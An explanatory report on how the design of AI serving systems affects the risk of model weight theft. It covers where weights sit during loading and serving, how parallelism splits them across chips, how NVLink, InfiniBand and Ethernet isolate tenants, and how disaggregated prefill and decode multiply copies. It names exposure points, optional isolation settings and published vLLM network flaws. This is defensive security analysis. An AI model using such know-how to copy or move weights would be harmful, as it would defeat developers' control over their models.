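# How the design of AI serving systems affects the risk of model weight theft

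## What model weights are and where they sit while a model is running

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, turns text into lists of numbers and multiplies them by very large tables of weights, layer after layer. The result is a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Training adjusts the weights until these predictions are good. Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference or serving, reads the weights without changing them.

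Most developers of leading ("frontier") models keep their weights secret. They also have to serve those models to enormous numbers of people at once, using many chips in many buildings, some of which belong to other companies, and each chip needs all or part of the weights. The design of the serving system therefore affects the risk of theft, because it determines where copies of the weights exist and who can get near them.

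### Why a full copy is enough

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, singled out the weights for protection because they combine the computing time, training data and improvements in method that account for nearly all the cost of making a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Anyone who wants to reproduce such a model from scratch has to pay those costs again. Someone who already has the weights needs only two more things to run the model: accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as GPUs, and the architecture, which is the plan of layers into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and thought a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

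Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, give a fair test of the claim that a full copy of the weights is enough to run a model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) in a download of 1.56 terabytes. By 27 July, seven providers were already selling access to it (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The deployment report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how an outside user ran the model on two servers with eight GPUs each, with about 103 GB of weights on every GPU. One of the two software packages the user tried failed on that type of chip, and most of the official instructions assumed a newer one. Moonshot does supply instructions, as it does for the successor model, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. A thief with the weights of a secret model would have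 none, so a full copy is probably enough for a competent organisation with a small cluster, but less likely to be enough for a lone amateur.

A stolen copy is also out of its developer's control. Developers monitor requests on their own servers, so they can't see how a copy is used elsewhere. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that limits on content and use are often part of the weights themselves. These limits remain in a stolen copy, but whoever holds the weights can retrain them to remove the limits. The developer also can't recall a copy. RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

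Distillation is a way of copying a model without taking its weights. An imitator sends the model a great many questions and trains a second model on the answers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as training a smaller, cheaper model that mimics the original's behaviour, and lists model theft separately. According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That September the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, issued a joint warning about such campaigns with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Distillation produces only an imitation, whereas stolen weights are an exact copy of the original. The White House science adviser, Michael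 Kratsios, argued that developers who build on distillation should have little confidence in the models they get, in a memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Because distillation uses answers that the service exists to give out, defending against it means checking accounts and monitoring queries, and the arrangement of chips and memory behind the service hardly matters.

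### What the size of the weights does for the defender

The size of a weight file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) gives a size of about 1,560 GB for Kimi K3, or about 4.5 bits per weight, because Moonshot uses a mixture of formats, including a four-bit one. At sixteen bits per weight, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

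RAND considers the size of model weights an advantage for the defender, since terabytes are harder to copy unnoticed than a password or a page of source code. Transfer times support this when outbound bandwidth is limited. Copying Kimi K3 over a fully used connection of one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours, which gives a monitoring team a reasonable chance of noticing.

But engineers compress weights to make serving cheaper, and each round of compression leaves a thief less data to move. V4 Flash, the smallest of the four models in *Joint Effects*, is about 167 GB, which fits on a pocket drive. Data centres are also built to move weights quickly. In an example from NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading*, a set of servers at first took 76 minutes to load a 554 GiB model from shared storage, but only a little over five minutes after some tuning. At the faster rate, all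 of Kimi K3 would move in about a quarter of an hour. Size is therefore a real obstacle to moving weights out of a data centre, but not much of an obstacle to moving them between machines inside it.

### From storage to the accelerator

A finished model is kept in central storage as a set of files called a checkpoint. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of accelerators, describes two basic steps in loading it. The server reads the weights from storage into host memory, the ordinary memory attached to its CPU, and then transfers them to the GPU's memory. When the files are in cloud storage, the server often downloads them to its own disk first. AWS's *preloading models to high speed local storage to accelerate llm startup* describes a team that placed its model on a shared file system. Each new server ran 32 copying operations in parallel to copy the model to its local disk before it began work. Google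 Cloud's *Accelerate model downloads on GKE with NVIDIA Run:ai Model Streamer* describes a server that skips the full download and streams the model from storage in pieces, sending each piece towards the GPU as it arrives. The pieces still pass through a buffer in host memory.

The weights are finally loaded into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the very fast memory packaged with the accelerator, and stay there for as long as the model is in service. The table shows the usual arrangement at each stage when a developer rents its machines from a cloud company. In its own data centre, the developer administers everything.

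| Stop | Normally encrypted? | Who administers it on rented machines |
|---|---|---|
| Central storage | Yes, by default on the large clouds | The cloud company runs the service; the developer decides who may read the files |
| Server's local disk | Often, depending on the provider | The cloud company owns the disk; the developer's software uses it |
| Host memory | No, unless someone turns on special hardware protection | The developer, within its virtual machine; the cloud company controls the layer beneath |
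| Link from host to accelerator | No | The cloud company |
| HBM | No | The developer's software uses it; the cloud company owns the chip |

Disk encryption mainly protects against someone who steals the disk. It does little against an intruder with an authorized login, because the storage system decrypts the files for anyone with permission to read them. In the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the weights are not encrypted at all. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the accelerator needs the weights at full speed every time it runs the model, and that encrypting the memory would slow those reads prohibitively. Confidential computing, which processes data inside hardware that shuts out the machine's operator, encrypts the link and controls who may read HBM, but according to the paper it leaves the contents of HBM unencrypted.

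Loading a model also leaves copies of its weights behind. Linux, the operating system on most servers, automatically keeps recently read files in spare host memory, which makes restarts faster. Two studies of how long models take to start, *Breaking the Ice* (2026) and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), had to clear this cache to make the server read from disk. So after a normal start, the weights may well be on the server's disk, in its host memory and on its accelerators at the same time.

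### One request, in two phases

Suppose a user uploads a long contract and asks whether it allows early termination. The service sends the request to a replica, a complete running copy of the model that may occupy one accelerator or many.

The replica starts with prefill, in which it processes all the tokens of the contract and the question together. In every layer, it multiplies each token's representation *x* by two weight matrices, *W*<sub>K</sub> and *W*<sub>V</sub>, to get a "key" and a "value" for that token. The replica saves these in the KV cache because the model needs them again to process later tokens. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

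Decode then generates the rest, one token at a time. At each step the accelerators take the newest token, read the weights they need from HBM, read the KV cache, add one more key and value to it, and produce the next token. In the basic version of this procedure, a 500-token answer requires reading the weights about 500 times.

The cache can be much larger than the weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports 17 GiB of weights and 72 GiB of KV cache for a single conversation at the maximum length of 512,000 tokens, or about 144 KiB per token. The cache holds products such as *W*<sub>K</sub>*x* and never the matrix *W*<sub>K</sub> itself, so someone who stole it would breach the user's privacy but would not have a model to run.

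The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has 375 billion parameters but reads only 47 GiB of weights in a decode step. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. The experts hold 97% of the stored parameters. In ordinary serving, the accelerators keep every expert loaded because the next token may need any of them, so the experts not in use can't be kept somewhere safer.

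### The four zones of a data centre

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which NIST published for comment in July 2026, divides an AI data centre into four zones by function. The scheme comes from earlier NIST work on supercomputers.

The computing zone contains the servers, their accelerators and the interconnect that carries data between accelerators. The weights are in use here, and the draft places both the model parameters and the KV cache in the zone's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The storage zone holds the checkpoint files and includes both local disks and central storage. A server's own disk therefore belongs to the storage zone even though the server is in the computing zone, so weights can move between the zones without leaving the server.

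The access zone connects the system to the outside world. A gateway there checks who is making each request, passes requests to the right servers and returns the answers, while separate transfer machines handle bulk data. Weights don't need to be stored in this zone, but a copy leaving through the normal network route would have to pass through it. Guo and Tomlinson note that high-security sites can limit the rate of traffic there.

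The management zone does not need weights either. It schedules jobs, keeps logs and lets administrators configure the other machines. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators restart the machine or replace its firmware remotely, whatever the main operating system is doing. An intruder in the management zone might therefore control every server that holds weights, so considering only the places where weights are stored would miss this risk.

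The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to separate work, though these also matter a good deal for protecting the weights.

### Why serving is harder to enclose than training

In security engineering, a system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to reach an asset. A trust boundary separates the components an owner relies on from those the owner assumes may be hostile. In a rented data centre, different parties may draw this boundary in different places. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and the data centre operator has to guard against harmful code from both.

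Jain and colleagues argue that a model crosses this boundary when it moves from training to serving. During training, the weights change constantly and stay within a few tightly managed clusters. A model in service is a fixed checkpoint, so an observer who sees one part of it today and another next week has seen two parts of the same checkpoint.

Serving also creates more copies of the weights, because each replica has to load the whole model. According to *InstantInfer* (2026), providers load a model when they start it on demand, add replicas to handle a burst of requests, update the weights or change the configuration, or restart a machine after a crash. Each load copies the weights from storage again. In *InstantInfer*'s measurements, a model that was ready produced its first token in 0.08 to 0.81 seconds, and when a model was not ready, starting it up accounted for more than 99% of the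 wait. A provider that cares about speed therefore has a strong commercial reason to keep its models in memory around the clock.

A developer could in principle disconnect a training cluster from the internet for most of a run, but it can't do that with a commercial service, which has to answer requests from outside users. RAND describes this need for constant availability as a difficult constraint on isolating the weights.

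The contrast between training and serving is one of degree, and it is weakest at the end of training. Training runs save checkpoints frequently, and the last one may be the file that goes into service. Some developers now also train across several sites, which sends traffic over long-distance links. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the top of RAND's five-level scale of protection, places every system with direct access to weights, whether for training or serving, inside isolated "weight enclaves". During serving, the weights never change and the software uses them in one fixed way, which helps the defender because hardly anyone needs to read them out freely. RAND recommends interfaces that resist copying for this reason. Jain and colleagues consider inference a high-risk phase, but also the easiest to protect with software.

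### Three positions outside the serving system

Jain and colleagues draw their trust boundary around the developer's virtual machine, its serving software, and the drivers and firmware of the accelerators assigned to it, leaving everything else in the building outside. They then sort possible thieves into three groups by position.

A neighbouring host is another server, or another customer's virtual machine, on the same infrastructure. It has no part in serving the model but can reach some of the same networks or hardware. A neighbouring accelerator is a chip that belongs to a different customer and shares the interconnect with the chips that hold the weights. Physical access means that a person, such as a maintenance worker or an intruder in the building, can get to the server itself. A thief in any of these positions tries to obtain raw data from memory or from a link without breaking into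 the serving software.

The evidence behind the categories is uneven. Jain and colleagues tested their defence against versions of two published attacks, one in the neighbouring-host category and one that requires physical access, using models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, far below frontier size. They ran no experiment for the neighbouring accelerator. They acknowledge that large models usually occupy whole servers, so a frontier model is less likely than a small one to share a server with a stranger's virtual machine. It could still share a network or an interconnect with strangers.

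Their scheme assumes that the serving machine can be trusted, so it also leaves out anyone who already controls that machine, whether a dishonest administrator or an intruder with stolen credentials. Guo and Tomlinson treat insiders as a separate threat, including AI agents with access to internal systems.

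## Splitting one model across many chips

The largest models do not fit in the memory of one accelerator chip, so the serving software splits the weights across several. It can split them within each layer (tensor parallelism), between layers (pipeline parallelism) or between experts (expert parallelism), and big deployments often combine these methods. The choice determines how much of the model each chip holds and what the chips send one another. Splitting a model across many chips can make it harder to steal, but probably by less than one might hope.

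### Tensor parallelism on a small matrix

Suppose a model represents a token by two numbers, *x* = (1, 2), and has to multiply them by a weight matrix *W* whose first row is (3, 1) and whose second row is (2, 4). On a single chip the calculation is

*xW* = (1×3 + 2×2, 1×1 + 2×4) = (7, 9).

Two accelerators, A and B, can share the job. If the software splits *W* by columns, A stores (3, 2) and B stores (1, 4), and both receive all of *x*. A computes 7 and B computes 9, so the full answer is (7, 9).

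If the software cuts *W* by rows instead, A stores (3, 1) and needs only the first number of *x*, while B stores (2, 4) and needs only the second. A computes 1×(3, 1) = (3, 1) and B computes 2×(2, 4) = (4, 8). The correct output is the sum of these results, (7, 9), so the accelerators must add them and each receive the total. This operation is called all-reduce.

Serving software normally cuts one matrix by columns and the next by rows. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains that this works well because the column cut leaves its output already divided in the way the row cut needs. If the next matrix has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), A already has the 7 and stores the first row, so it computes (7, 0). B has the 9 and stores the second row, so it computes (18, 9). One all-reduce adds these to give (25, 9), so the two multiplications need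 only one exchange between the chips. Between the multiplications, a real model also applies a simple function to each number, which each chip can do alone.

A transformer layer, the repeating unit of most current language models, contains two such pairs of matrices. One pair belongs to attention, the step in which tokens draw on earlier tokens. This pair is split between attention heads, sub-units that work in parallel, so each accelerator gets some complete heads, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes. The other pair is the feed-forward part of the layer. Each pair needs one all-reduce, so a layer needs two, the count that *TD-Pipe* (2025) also gives. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 126 layers and so needs 252 all-reduces for every token it generates. Engineers therefore put the accelerators of a tensor-parallel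 group as close together as they can.

The numbers that cross the links in these exchanges are inputs and partial results, not weights.

### Cutting by layer and by expert

Pipeline parallelism assigns each group of accelerators a consecutive set of complete layers. The first group runs a token through the early layers and passes the result to the next group. Each token needs only one transfer at each boundary between groups, so the method tolerates slower links.

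*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta combined the two methods to run its 405-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, on 16 GPUs in two machines. Meta used tensor parallelism inside each machine and pipeline parallelism between them. If the layers divide evenly, each machine holds half of them in full, and each of its GPUs holds an eighth of every layer in that half.

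Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across accelerators. In every layer that has experts, the software sends each token to the accelerators that hold its experts (a "dispatch"), then collects and adds up the results (a "combine"). According to *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026), fast implementations add up the outputs of experts on the same GPU before sending the result, which reduces traffic.

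With this method, the share on each chip is harder to calculate. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an overview of how it served its V3 and R1 models, and the cloud provider Atlas Cloud reprinted it. Each layer has 256 routed experts, and each token uses eight of them. DeepSeek added 32 duplicates, for a total of 288. For prefill, it spread these over four servers, with nine on each GPU. For decode, it used 18 servers with 144 GPUs in total, so each GPU held two routed experts, less than 1% of the layer's 256. But in both arrangements, every GPU also had its own copy of the attention layers and of a "shared" expert that all tokens use, so one decode group contained 144 copies of those parts.

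Such duplication can also occur under tensor parallelism. The vLLM project, which develops an open-source package for serving models, notes that when the package splits DeepSeek-V3 this way, each GPU still has to hold its own copy of some of the attention matrices. So when a model is split across *N* chips, each chip holds on average at least one *N*th of the weights, and often more.

| Method | What one chip holds | What chips exchange for each token |
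|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every matrix that the software cuts, and all of the rest | Partial results, twice per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Complete layers, but only some of them | The output of one group, once per boundary |
| Expert parallelism | Some complete experts from each layer, often with all of the attention layers | Tokens sent to experts and results sent back, in every expert layer |

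Developers have a commercial reason to spread experts across many GPUs. In NVIDIA's tests, spreading them over 32 GPUs produced up to 1.8 times as many output tokens per GPU as spreading them over fewer. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a similar arrangement in 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on NVIDIA racks of 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's software also redistributes busy and idle experts among the GPUs to balance the load, so expert weights can move while a model is in service, not just at startup.

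### The arithmetic of shares and copies

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because several companies have published how they run it. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 405 GB. Splitting them evenly across eight accelerators puts about 51 GB on each. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 GB of HBM, so each chip would have roughly 29 GB left for the KV cache and working memory.

At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 810 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s. Snowflake's *Achieve Low-Latency and High-Throughput Inference with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B* confirms that the two-byte version does not fit on one server with eight H100s. Dell ran the one-byte version on one such server and the two-byte version on two, and vLLM (2024) recommended the one-byte format for anyone who wanted to use a single server.

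On 16 accelerators, 810 GB again comes to about 51 GB each. Halving the precision leaves each chip's share unchanged, but the complete model then fits in one server instead of two. Compression therefore reduces both the size of the file a thief would have to steal and the number of machines they would have to reach.

Dividing a model's size by the number of chips only approximates how much each chip holds. In the 16-GPU deployment of Kimi K3 described earlier, the user found about 103 GB of weights on each GPU, while an equal share of the model's 1,560 GB would be 97.5 GB. Parts duplicated across GPUs probably account for most of the difference.

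A popular service needs many replicas. If a developer runs 100 replicas of the 405 GB model on eight accelerators each, the 800 accelerators hold 100 full copies of the model in HBM, or 40.5 terabytes of weights. The developer has to protect every copy, because a thief needs only one to have the whole model. Host memory and local disks may hold more copies.

The number of replicas affects the risk of physical theft more than the risk from stolen passwords or software flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that each replica had an independent 0.1% chance per year of a theft by someone with physical access to its server. The chance of at least one theft per year among 100 replicas would be 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%. The risks from stolen passwords and software flaws aren't independent, because replicas run the same software and often have the same administrators. One administrator's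 login might expose all 100 replicas or none, so removing half of them would help very little against this kind of threat.

### Does splitting protect the weights?

Splitting does limit what someone can steal if they can reach only one accelerator. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if an operator does not properly clear an accelerator's memory between customers, the next customer may be able to read the previous one's data. In the Llama example, that customer would find at most an eighth of the weights. Under tensor parallelism, that eighth is a strip from each matrix, which isn't enough to run the model.

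But the other seven shares are usually in the same server. All eight accelerators run under the same operating system, use the same drivers and have the same administrators. Someone who controls the server can access all eight about as easily as one, and may also find the whole model on the server's disk. Even when a replica occupies two servers, they tend to be under the same control. Dell configured its two servers identically and connected them with one network. Identical configuration is to be expected, because serving software is easiest to run on matching machines.

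In tensor parallelism, each accelerator stores its share of the weights in readable form. Accelerator A in the small example holds half of the real matrix, including the 3. The split was not designed to keep the weights secret, unlike a technique from cryptography called secret sharing. To share the number 3 between two people this way, one could pick a random number from a suitable range, say 58, then give 58 to the first person and −55 to the second. The two numbers add up to 3, but neither reveals the 3 by itself.

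Engineers could not easily turn the existing split into secret sharing. For an incomplete set of shares to reveal nothing, each share must be at least as large as the secret. Each of the eight accelerators would then have to store at least 405 GB, but engineers split the model because no single accelerator could hold that much. Weaker schemes can use smaller shares, but they give up part of the guarantee.

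The serving software splits an ordinary checkpoint when it starts, and it can split the same checkpoint across two, four or eight accelerators, so the shares are not tied to particular chips. The number of chips affects the order in which the system adds partial results, which affects rounding. These differences are a nuisance for researchers, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) aims to remove them. They do not prevent a thief from running stolen weights on a different number of chips.

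The protection from splitting a model depends mostly on whether different people and systems control the shares. A developer could in principle place the two halves of a pipeline under separate administrators, perhaps in separate companies' data centres, so that neither administrator could reach a full copy. Pipeline parallelism would suit this better than tensor parallelism, which would have to send hundreds of exchanges per token over the connection between the halves. Answers would be slower and operations more complicated, and the developer would still have to keep the complete checkpoint somewhere. None of the deployments described here uses this arrangement, because their developers split the model to make it fit and run fast.

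### The interconnect as a way to the weights

Splitting a model also adds links between the accelerators in a replica, and these links need to be defended. They must be very fast, so engineers build them to move data in and out of memory with as little checking and delay as possible.

Oracle, which rents out large GPU clusters, distinguishes three networks in them. The front-end network connects servers to storage, other cloud services and sometimes the internet. The back-end network carries traffic between servers using remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's operating system. That memory can include the accelerator's HBM, which holds the weights. The third network is the accelerator interconnect, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, through which accelerators can use one another's memory almost as if it were their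 own. NVLink used to connect only GPUs within a single server, but in NVIDIA's current rack-scale systems it connects 72 GPUs into one NVLink domain, enough for nine replicas of the 405 GB model.

Even with these capabilities, software normally has to make a region of memory available before another machine on the network can read the weights stored there. An intruder would also need a connection to the network, so the operator has to decide carefully who gets one. Encryption is at best a partial defense, because confidential computing can protect NVLink traffic but, according to Jain and colleagues, does not extend to the InfiniBand or Ethernet networks between racks.

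In a rented data centre, the cloud company operates the switches, and Jain and colleagues note that the same switches may carry traffic from several customers, or tenants. The main way to protect tenants from each other is to divide the network into partitions.

### How operators separate tenants

Dividing an NVLink rack into partitions is optional. In NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*, a rack starts with one default partition that contains all 72 GPUs. An operator can replace it with smaller partitions, each with its own links, and a GPU can belong to only one at a time. According to NVIDIA's manual for the NVLink switches, GPUs in different partitions have no communication path between them.

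NVIDIA tells operators to check whether they need partitions before setting them up, because the job scheduler and the controls on sharing memory often isolate users well enough. Changing the partitions also interrupts running work, so operators have to schedule a maintenance window. The advice seems reasonable for a company whose own teams share a rack, or for a developer that rents a whole rack. It is less reassuring when unrelated customers share one, because if the scheduler failed to keep them apart, there would be no hardware barrier between their GPUs within the default partition.

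Whether different tenants share an NVLink domain depends on the operator. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, part of the guide to its software for running shared clusters, allows several tenants to have partitions in the same domain. Another version of that page, apparently an older one, describes each domain as dedicated to a single tenant. The neighbouring accelerator in Jain and colleagues' threat model is present only in a shared domain, where keeping it out depends on the partitions being correct.

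Keeping the partitions correct takes continuous work. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* describes a monitor that compares the actual partitions with the intended ones, by default every minute. It skips racks where nothing seems to have changed, but gives each rack a full check every ten minutes. Only the full check catches changes made directly on the switch side. When a tenant leaves, the software removes their GPUs from the partition before it offers the machine to anyone else.

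NVIDIA also warns that NVLink partitions do not isolate tenants on other networks or in storage. Even if an operator partitions a rack correctly, it still has to separate the same tenants on InfiniBand or Ethernet.

InfiniBand, a common choice for the network between racks, comes from supercomputing. Oracle explains that InfiniBand's designers expected many users within one trusted organisation, not tenants who might attack each other. The subnet manager, the software that configures the network, communicates over the same network as the tenants' servers. Oracle also rents out whole servers and gives customers full administrative control of them, so it has to assume that a tenant may use that control to attack the network.

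InfiniBand enforces partitions with a 16-bit key in each packet. Both the switch and the signed firmware on the server's network card reject packets with the wrong key. Every machine also belongs to a default partition so that the subnet manager can reach it. A "full" member of that partition can communicate with every other member, while a "limited" member can reach only full members. Oracle gives its tenants limited membership, so their servers can communicate only with the subnet manager within that partition.

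NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning* says that a misconfigured server cannot bypass this separation because the network enforces it, provided the operator has secured the subnet manager properly. That condition is important because, as Oracle found, a tenant with full control of a server could alter the hardware identifier that the network uses to assign partitions. To prevent this, Oracle records every identifier when the racks are built and gives the subnet manager a complete map of the network, so that the subnet manager disables any connection that doesn't match. Oracle also protects each device's settings with a separate key that it changes daily, and says that most InfiniBand installations use one key for the whole network.

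Operators have to turn on many of these protections themselves. In its InfiniBand security guidelines, NVIDIA tells them to set up a partition for each tenant, restrict ordinary machines to limited membership of the default partition, and enable the management keys. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Setup* lists such settings as required for a site with several tenants. The company has since packaged them into ready-made profiles. When it announced the profiles, it acknowledged that its isolation features "remain underutilized", which it attributed to InfiniBand being less widely understood than Ethernet. The basic profile is for a single tenant, so a cloud company has to choose one of the two stricter ones.

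Ethernet is more familiar to security teams. On Oracle's Ethernet clusters, a server can't use the back-end network until it authenticates, and the switch then places it in its tenant's section.

Serving software often assumes that somebody else has secured the network between servers. vLLM's *Security* guide calls all communication between servers "insecure by default", including tensor and pipeline parallel traffic, and tells users to put the servers on an isolated network. Two published flaws are in code that vLLM uses for tensor parallelism across several servers. OSV's vulnerability database entry *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* describes the more serious one, which could let an attacker with access to the local network run code on the servers. It affected only an older engine that was already off by default. The maintainers decided not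 to repair it, because the repair would have been invasive and they thought few people used that arrangement, and recommended a secure network instead. OSV's *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment* describes the other, which let anyone who could reach the main server's open port receive data meant for the other servers. According to the maintainers, this data was internal state of no use to an attacker, and a firewall on the port would block the access. Neither entry reports a theft of weights, but in both cases the cluster's safety depended on the security of its network.

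In their draft, Guo and Tomlinson recommend a stricter approach, often called zero trust, in which every user, device and application must continuously prove its identity, even inside the data centre. This is hard to reconcile with serving software that trusts any machine on its network. They list leakage between tenants as a threat and include the separation of tenants' performance in their criteria for choosing a network, but they don't prescribe partition settings. They also acknowledge that AI data centres have no established security standards of their own. For now, a developer that wants to check whether its cloud provider has separated tenants properly must rely mostly on the vendors' guides, and would need the provider to disclose which optional settings it has turned on.

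## Separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers

Disaggregated serving runs prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the answer) on separate groups of machines. Each group usually holds a full copy of the weights, whereas splitting a model spreads one copy over many chips. Disaggregated serving also needs extra software to pass data between the groups and decide how many machines each should have. This software runs on the machines that hold the weights, or can open connections to them, so flaws in it could help an attacker steal the weights.

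### Why the two phases suit different machines

An accelerator has to read each weight matrix from HBM and multiply the tokens by it. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calculates which step takes longer. If a matrix has *h* rows and *n* columns at two bytes per weight, reading it takes 2*hn*/*B* seconds, where *B* is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. Multiplying *b* tokens by it takes 2*bhn* operations, or 2*bhn*/*F* seconds on a chip that performs *F* operations per second. The multiplication takes at least as long as the reading only if *b* ≥ *F*/*B*. NVIDIA's A100, an older accelerator, performs 312 trillion operations and reads 2 trillion bytes per second, so it needs to work on at least 156 tokens at once to use its full computing power.

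Prefill easily passes this threshold because a long contract contains thousands of tokens, so computing power limits prefill. In decode, each conversation adds only one new token per step, so a chip serving a single user would spend nearly all its time reading weights. Serving software avoids this by decoding many conversations together in a batch, but each conversation needs memory for its own KV cache, which limits batch size. Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches. If each token uses two of eight experts, a batch of 156 tokens gives each expert only 39 tokens on average.

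Many serving systems run both phases on the same accelerators. *DualScale* (2026) explains that a long new prompt can then delay answers already in progress, so users see the text stall. Using separate machines for each phase prevents this. It also lets the operator choose different hardware for each phase and add machines only to the phase that needs them.

### How a request moves between the groups

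NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a typical sequence for Dynamo, the company's open-source software for coordinating serving machines. Suppose again that a user uploads a contract and asks about early termination. A frontend server first checks the request and converts the text to tokens. A router then chooses a prefill worker, which is a running copy of the serving software with the model loaded on one or more GPUs. The router can consider how busy each worker is and whether it already has cached results for part of the prompt.

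The prefill worker computes the KV cache and sends the router a short description of how to fetch the cache. The router passes this description to a decode worker along with the request. The decode worker uses the NIXL transfer library to copy the cache directly from the prefill worker's GPU memory into its own. It then generates the answer token by token, and the frontend turns the tokens into text for the user.

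At the 144 KiB per token given earlier for a model with 7 billion parameters, a contract of 20,000 tokens produces a cache of about 2.7 GiB to copy. Operators want this transfer to be fast because the user is waiting. Large transfers between GPU memories are routine in such a service, so volume alone is a poor warning sign of theft inside the cluster.

### From research to common practice

*Disaggregated inferencing*, a page of technical notes, traces the idea to Splitwise, a system Microsoft described in 2023. Splitwise ran prefill on H100 accelerators and decode on older A100s, which was cheaper and handled more requests than running both phases on H100s. *DistServe* (2024) focused on how many requests a GPU can serve while meeting response-time targets, and reported costs per query up to 7.4 times lower. Moonshot AI built a third early system, Mooncake, for its Kimi service.

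These systems differ in where they place work, how they manage caches and whether they mix types of hardware. Mooncake also pools memory for its caches. According to *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), all these systems keep a request on a prefill machine until prefill is complete, then send the cache to a decode machine.

In March 2026, *Not All Prefills Are Equal* called the separation of prefill and decode the industry standard. It lists all the major serving packages, including vLLM, SGLang and Dynamo, as supporting the method, and DeepSeek and Google's Gemini as using it at large scale. The gains depend heavily on the workload and on the system used for comparison. In vLLM's *Next-Level Inference*, engineers from AMD and Embedded LLM separated the phases within one server of eight AMD accelerators. The server then completed 2.5 times as many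 requests within the response-time targets as before. They tested only one model at one rate of requests, so the figure may not apply to other services.

DeepSeek has published more about its machines than most developers have. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the smallest prefill unit has four servers with 32 GPUs, and the smallest decode unit has 40 servers with 320 GPUs. In the later arrangement described in the previous section, DeepSeek kept the four-server prefill unit but reduced the decode unit to 18 servers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports an average output of 1,850 tokens per second per GPU for that decode unit.

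Outsiders have since reproduced the design. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a version on 12 servers with 96 H100s in total. It processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens per second per server. That is nearly 2,800 output tokens per second per GPU, though on a different chip and with test prompts of a fixed length.

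LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes how engineers served that newer DeepSeek model on H20 accelerators, which have far less computing power than NVIDIA's current chips. They used H20s with 96 GB of memory for prefill and H20s with 141 GB for decode, because only decode has to keep a cache for every active conversation. They found that no single arrangement suited all requests, so they sent short and long prompts to different prefill units and used one decode arrangement for fast answers and another for large numbers of users.

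| Deployment | Smallest prefill unit | Smallest decode unit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 4 servers | 40 servers |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, later arrangement | 4 servers | 18 servers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, short prompts and fast answers, in LMSYS | 2 servers | 2 servers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, long prompts and many users, in LMSYS | 4 servers | 4 servers |

Every unit in the table contains at least one full copy of the model.

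### How many copies, and where

Both groups need the whole model. A prefill worker runs the prompt through every layer to compute that layer's keys and values for the KV cache, and a decode worker runs each new token through the same layers. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* proposes a system, KAIROS, in which decode machines with spare capacity take over some of the prefill work. They can do this only because they hold the whole model.

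The smallest possible service therefore needs two copies of the model instead of one. A large service would have many copies anyway, and separating the phases could raise or lower that number. *SLO-Aware Compute Resource Allocation for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) gives an example with a DeepSeek model and a target of 5 million tokens per minute. With three prefill and three decode workers, each apparently on its own server, the service reached about 3.6 million tokens per minute before answers became too slow. Adding a fourth decode worker raised this to about 4.8 million and brought the number of full copies to seven. If an undivided service needed ten servers for the same traffic, each with its own copy, separating the phases would reduce the number of copies from ten to seven.

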